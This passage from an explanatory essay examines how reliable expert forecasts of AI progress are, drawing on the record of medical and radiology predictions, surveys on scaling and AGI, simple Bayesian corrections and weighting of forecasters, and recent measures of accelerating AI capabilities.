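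That score can change over time. In 2023 the researchers got credit for doubting that AI would soon match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, but by November 2025 that forecast was one of their largest errors.

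## What the record implies for expert disagreement about scaling

AI researchers also disagree about whether and when AI will reach expert level at most kinds of work, a much broader forecast than any in the medical record. Much of the argument is about scaling, which means improving AI by using more computing power, more data and larger models. Optimists think scaling could be nearly enough by itself, while sceptics think AI will need new methods, whose discovery nobody can schedule. Researchers usually use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that could do most work at expert level, though they disagree about whether it must also be cheap or able to control a robot.

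### How experts divide

The clearest evidence of scepticism is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society. The survey received 475 replies, and TechSpot reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

Most respondents (67%) were mainly affiliated with academia and only 19% worked in corporate research, so the survey included few people from the companies that train the largest models. About a fifth were students. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the questions on AGI were optional too, the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

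A panel of 24 researchers wrote the report that accompanied the survey. According to The Decoder, they think current systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously, lack the structured memory of past events that people have, and reason poorly about causes. About 62% of respondents thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, an older approach that uses explicit rules or logic, as MYCIN did.

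Some of the best-known people in the field expect AGI soon. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in early 2024 that AGI would be a reality in five years, "give or take". In 2023 Hinton expected it in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

These forecasts don't directly contradict the AAAI result, because its respondents judged only one route to AGI. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Someone could accept that forecast and still expect the decisive advance to come from a new method. The AAAI question also gave no date and didn't define when a method stops being "current", so nobody can score the answers.

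An older survey, described by Walsh, did include dates. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked AAAI's Fellows, its most distinguished members, when superintelligence would arrive, meaning AI far more capable than people in practically every field. None of those who replied expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. The respondents were right about the first ten years, since AI still scored below radiologists on difficult images in July 2026.

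### What counts as scaling now

The dispute has also become harder to define, because recent progress has come from several sources. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that this figure includes all stages of training. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

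Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, and researchers measure its errors as pretraining loss, where lower is better. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three Claude models that had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a wider gap for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

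A sceptic who said in 2024 that bigger pretraining runs would not be enough can cite these figures. But an optimist can reply that reinforcement learning uses computing power too, so doing more of it also counts as scaling.

Better methods and larger scale are also hard to separate because a method's benefit can depend on the scale at which it is used. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A new model design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that had never scaled up would have gained almost nothing from it.

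In one of the few experiments on the question, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better designs 3.7 times as efficient. But they used at most 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the experiment would have missed much of the benefit of designs that need scale.

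Research on algorithms needs computing power as well, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Doubling the labour alone raises the pace by 46%, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles it. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. AGI could therefore arrive early even if the AAAI respondents are right that larger versions of the 2024 methods would fall short. The medical forecasts are relevant to when AI will reach a given level by any method, since most of the forecasters predicted an outcome without specifying a method.

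### Discounting confident AI researchers

Some people take radiology as a reason to trust AI researchers less. Hinton understood neural networks as well as anyone, called the outcome "completely obvious", and was wrong about the specialty as a whole. If his expertise wasn't enough to forecast one profession, AI researchers' expertise should count for even less in forecasts about all work, most of which they have never done. The Pennsylvania Gazette applies the lesson to medicine, recommending "a generous dollop of skepticism" about predictions that AI will soon replace doctors.

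In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) apply the record to AI in general. They cite Hinton's forecast as a reason to discount confident AI researchers. They also argue that AI tools complement radiologists instead of replacing them, and Hinton has moved towards that view. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

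Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for an Open Philanthropy competition. The competition's definition of AGI required AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and they took this to mean AI already in use on a large scale. They estimated the probability of each necessary step, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Step needed by 2043 | Chance | Chance of reaching this point |
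|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation, delay caused by AI, war, pandemic or depression | 38% | 0.4% |

The result is very sensitive to the estimates for the ten steps (the last row combines five of them). If each step were half as likely to fail, the final figure would be 12% instead of 0.4%, which is within the 10–45% range of the competition's judges. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, but they defend each estimate and think that a final figure above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities.

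Hinton's forecast is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, since the researchers surveyed in 2016 had a fair record by 2023. Adjusting all their forecasts for optimism would also have made their worst error worse. They forecast 34 years for the Putnam mathematics competition, and adding 50% would have raised that to 51, when AI needed less than ten. The medical record therefore supports some distrust of individuals who call an outcome obvious, but not of the whole profession's estimates.

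### Discounting experts who say "never"

The opposite lesson is to distrust people who say a machine will never do their work. Most British GPs doubted a machine would ever replace them at diagnosis, less than six years before a model beat doctors on written cases. They also misjudged the order in which the abilities would arrive, so what people find hard in a job was a poor guide to what would be hard for a machine.

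These cases are one reason to doubt a forecast of "never." Another is that such a forecast needs an argument that no method could ever work, but doctors usually gave reasons why the machines of their time could not. The same objection applies to the quarter of AAAI Fellows who said superintelligence would never come, unless they had an argument that covers methods nobody has invented yet.

However, most sceptics about scaling don't say "never". The AAAI respondents doubted that current approaches would be enough, and there is a good precedent for that kind of doubt in medical AI. In 1987 Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits were right that rule-based programs needed more than extra rules, though wrong about what would replace those programs.

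That precedent is a reason to take the AAAI panel's list of weaknesses more seriously than the respondents' views on how to fix them. Current models may well plan badly and forget what they have done, but the solution may not be symbolic AI.

### Whether old forecasts about scans say anything about AGI

Some people would disregard the record of medical AI forecasts. In 2016, forecasters were extrapolating from image classifiers that needed a new set of labelled scans for each disease. A general-purpose model can attempt a new task from written instructions, so its abilities may extend to new tasks much faster. Several of the worst forecasts were also about jobs, which depend on pay, law and demand for scans, and the record contains only about four separate judgements about capability.

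Gans disagrees and compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. A canary may die for reasons other than gas, but while it is alive the miners can be fairly sure the air is safe. Radiologists seemed clearly at risk but are thriving, which Gans concludes should make us more confident that AI will not displace people in other jobs. He adds that the signal is far from perfect.

The strength of the canary argument depends on how likely radiologists were to keep their jobs until 2026 even if AI was eventually going to replace most skilled workers. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance of such replacement by 2045. If radiologists had a 90% chance of keeping their jobs until 2026 given eventual replacement, and were certain to keep them otherwise, the fact that they kept them lowers the 50% only to 47%. If they had a 30% chance, it lowers it to 23%. The 90% figure seems closer to the truth,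 because regulators, insurers and payment rules would have protected radiologists for years either way.

The record is still some evidence about how people forecast, whatever kind of network they have in mind. Erickson saw good results on stored images and expected routine use within a decade. Anyone who infers from an exam score that AI can do a lawyer's or an accountant's job is reasoning in a similar way. People have also argued before that the latest technology is general enough to break the old pattern. In 2016 Erickson argued that AI's success with ordinary photographs would carry over to scans, and he was partly right. Finally, forecasts of AI that can do nearly all work include radiology, so a long delay in automating radiology would delay the outcome they predict.

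### Separating what AI can do from what it changes

Another approach is to correct forecasts of capability and forecasts of social effect separately. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor provide a framework for this. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes inventing a method, making products from it, and the diffusion of those products through society. Language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Diffusion begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps, and continues as people and organisations adapt to them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between greater capability and its effects on society, with benefits and risks arising when people deploy the technology.

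Eye screening fits this account well. A network matched ophthalmologists in a test in 2016, but American clinics still hardly used the technology seven years later. That delay was in adoption, so lengthening every AI forecast because of it would wrongly push back forecasts of capability too. Prospect similarly connects Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to the Mayo Clinic, which has adopted AI widely and hired more radiologists.

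The distinction also applies to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% estimate for AGI by 2043. They gave a 24% chance to the two steps that concern only algorithms and learning together. The remaining steps, which concern costs, robots, factories and society, lower the estimate to 0.4%, so it is the wrong figure for a reader who wants to know what software will be able to do.

The record of medical AI forecasts supports treating the two kinds of forecast separately, but on a strict reading it doesn't show which kind had the larger errors, so we can't use it to correct each one separately. Hospitals may also be unusually slow to adopt AI. British GPs, by contrast, took up chatbots within a few years, and they didn't need a billing code or a new camera to do so.

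AI companies can adopt their own models faster still. Tadepalli reports that METR, an organisation that assesses AI models, estimates that Anthropic's research has accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half once the extra computing power for research is counted. On either figure, a model can have a large effect inside one company long before most workplaces use it, so slow adoption elsewhere does not by itself show that society has plenty of time to respond.

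### From a track record to a correction

Suppose an expert predicts that AI will reach a certain level in five years. To correct that forecast for past errors, we need an initial estimate of how wrong such forecasts tend to be, and some past cases to revise that estimate.

A reasonable starting assumption is that the typical wait ratio for experts of this kind is probably near 1, with a 95% chance that it lies between about 0.5 and 2. Individual forecasts scatter around it, and we can assume a standard deviation of one doubling. If the typical ratio is 1, this scatter would put 34% of forecasts within 30% of the right length, close to the 38–39% that Fye and colleagues found for technology forecasts of up to ten years.

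With normal distributions on the base-2 logarithms of the ratios, the corrected forecast is

corrected median = 5 × 2^(L × n / (n + 4))

where n is the number of independent past cases and L is the average of their base-2 logarithms. The 4 comes from the two assumptions. It is the squared scatter of individual forecasts (1²) divided by the squared uncertainty about the typical ratio (0.5²). If the past cases are related, with a correlation of r between their errors, n becomes n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

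Now suppose that three past forecasts all took twice as long as expected, so that L is 1.

| Past cases, each with a ratio of 2 | Independent cases (n) | Corrected median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.0 years | 1.9 to 13.5 years |
| Three with the same cause | 1 | 5.7 years | 2.2 to 15.2 years |
| Three partly related (r = 0.5) | 1.5 | 6.0 years | 2.3 to 15.9 years |
| Three independent | 3 | 6.7 years | 2.6 to 17.4 years |
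| Thirty independent | 30 | 9.2 years | 3.7 to 22.7 years |

Even three fully independent cases, all wrong in the same direction, add only 21 months to the forecast's median. Its range was already so wide that the added months barely change what a careful person should plan for. It would take dozens of such cases to justify nearly doubling the forecast.

The actual medical record changes the forecast even less. Its four separate judgements about capability have ratios of about 2.2, 0.95, above 2.0 and 0.3. If Hinton's ratio is entered as 2.0, the corrected median is 5.1 years, because the GPs' pessimism offsets most of the others' optimism. If Hinton's ratio turns out to be 4, the median becomes 5.6 years. The GPs arguably don't belong in a correction for technologists who name early dates. Without them, and with Hinton's ratio at 2.0, the median is 6.1 years.

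The starting belief matters more than any of these choices. Someone who thinks the typical ratio could easily be anywhere from a quarter to four would replace the 4 in the formula with 1. Three independent ratios of 2 would then turn a five-year forecast into 8.4 years. People who draw strong conclusions from Hinton's mistake may therefore have started out less sure than others that expert forecasts were unbiased. They may also be counting several predictions about radiologists as separate evidence.

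### Weighting two experts who disagree

A track record can also help decide between two experts. A standard method starts with equal weights, multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened, and then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

Suppose Hinton's "completely obvious" meant 95%, a sceptic in 2016 gave the same event 50%, and the two start with equal weight. If the event was AI doing better than radiologists on some single findings, it happened, and Hinton's weight rises to 66%. If the event was AI doing better across the whole specialty by 2021, it didn't happen, and his weight falls to 9%. Now suppose an optimist, who gets Hinton's weight, gives AGI an 80% chance by some date, and the sceptic gives it 20%. Their combined estimate is 59% under the first reading of Hinton's sentence and 25% under the second, a difference of 34 points.

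Forecasts with stated probabilities avoid this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities that two groups in the institute's 2022 tournament assigned to AI results that later occurred. Those results include scores on MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

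| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The same groups forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The domain experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%, so weighting the groups equally gives 5%. If the four results are independent, their ratios multiply to 65 to 1 in favour of the domain experts, which raises the combined estimate to 8.9%. But all four reflect the rapid improvement of language models. If they are counted as a single result with the average ratio of 2.8, the estimate is 6.9%.

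Both groups gave each of the four results less than an even chance, so their AGI forecasts may also be too low. Giving more weight to the better forecasters can't correct this shared error, because a weighted average can't exceed 9%, the higher of the two forecasts.

### Whether accuracy carries over

These weights are useful only if people who forecast benchmarks well also forecast AGI well. The tournament provides limited evidence on this, because only 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

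Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Weighting the groups by their accuracy on all the questions would therefore give them nearly equal weight, while weighting them by their accuracy on the AI questions alone would favour the domain experts. Which weighting is better depends on whether accurate AI forecasts come from general forecasting skill or from specific knowledge of AI.

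Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Adjusting every forecast on the assumption that experts are too cautious about technology would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

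Short-term accuracy was also almost unrelated to participants' beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. So the most accurate short-term forecasters didn't share a distinctive view of the long term that others could adopt. Their skill may still carry over to long-term forecasts, but nobody can score those yet.

This weakens the common practice of supporting bold forecasts by citing the forecaster's track record. Sanders lists prizes from several forecasting competitions as evidence of good judgement, including about $4,200 from a 2022 tournament on existential risks, apparently the one discussed above. Those prizes are good evidence of skill at questions that resolve within a few years, but much weaker evidence about AGI in 2043. In medicine, too, accuracy on one question did not carry over to another. Khosla was about right on diagnosis but wrong about radiologists' jobs,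 while Siegel has been right so far about jobs but underestimated what machines could do.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, combining forecasts was more useful than looking for the best forecaster. The group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The forecasts were made between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether people have since become better at forecasting AI.

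### How forecasts of general AI since 2022 have fared

Extending the trend would have been a poor way to forecast AI's general abilities after 2024, because progress sped up. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model can complete about half the time. It originally estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate for recent models of a doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. METR had warned in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it based this on only six models.

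Other measures show a similar change. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. The highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds that progress on the index became nearly twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

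Longer time horizons are also some evidence against the AAAI panel's doubts about long-term planning, since a model that can finish longer tasks probably plans better, although METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the improvement doesn't show whether larger pretraining runs alone would have been enough.

Pretraining seems to have sped up in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models, which the company measured on its own code, had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Radar Digital gives METR's range as four to ten times and notes that measures of capability didn't accelerate by nearly as much. Researchers don't agree on why, so inferring an earlier date for AGI directly from the fall in loss would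 be guesswork.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains a deeper weakness in comparisons of speed. No measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, where a one-degree rise is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Ten points on an index may be a small improvement at one level and a large one at another. Forecasts of a definite event, such as winning a gold medal, avoid this problem and are better for judging who was right.

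The forecasts made since 2022 that have come due mostly underestimated AI, but they are a selective sample because they are largely about benchmarks, where results arrive within a few years. The boldest forecasts of rapid progress are about AGI, and most aren't due yet. Altman's five-year forecast comes due in early 2029, and Hinton's range runs from 2028 to 2043. If AGI takes until 2060, many of these forecasts will turn out to have been too early, but nobody can count them as wrong yet.
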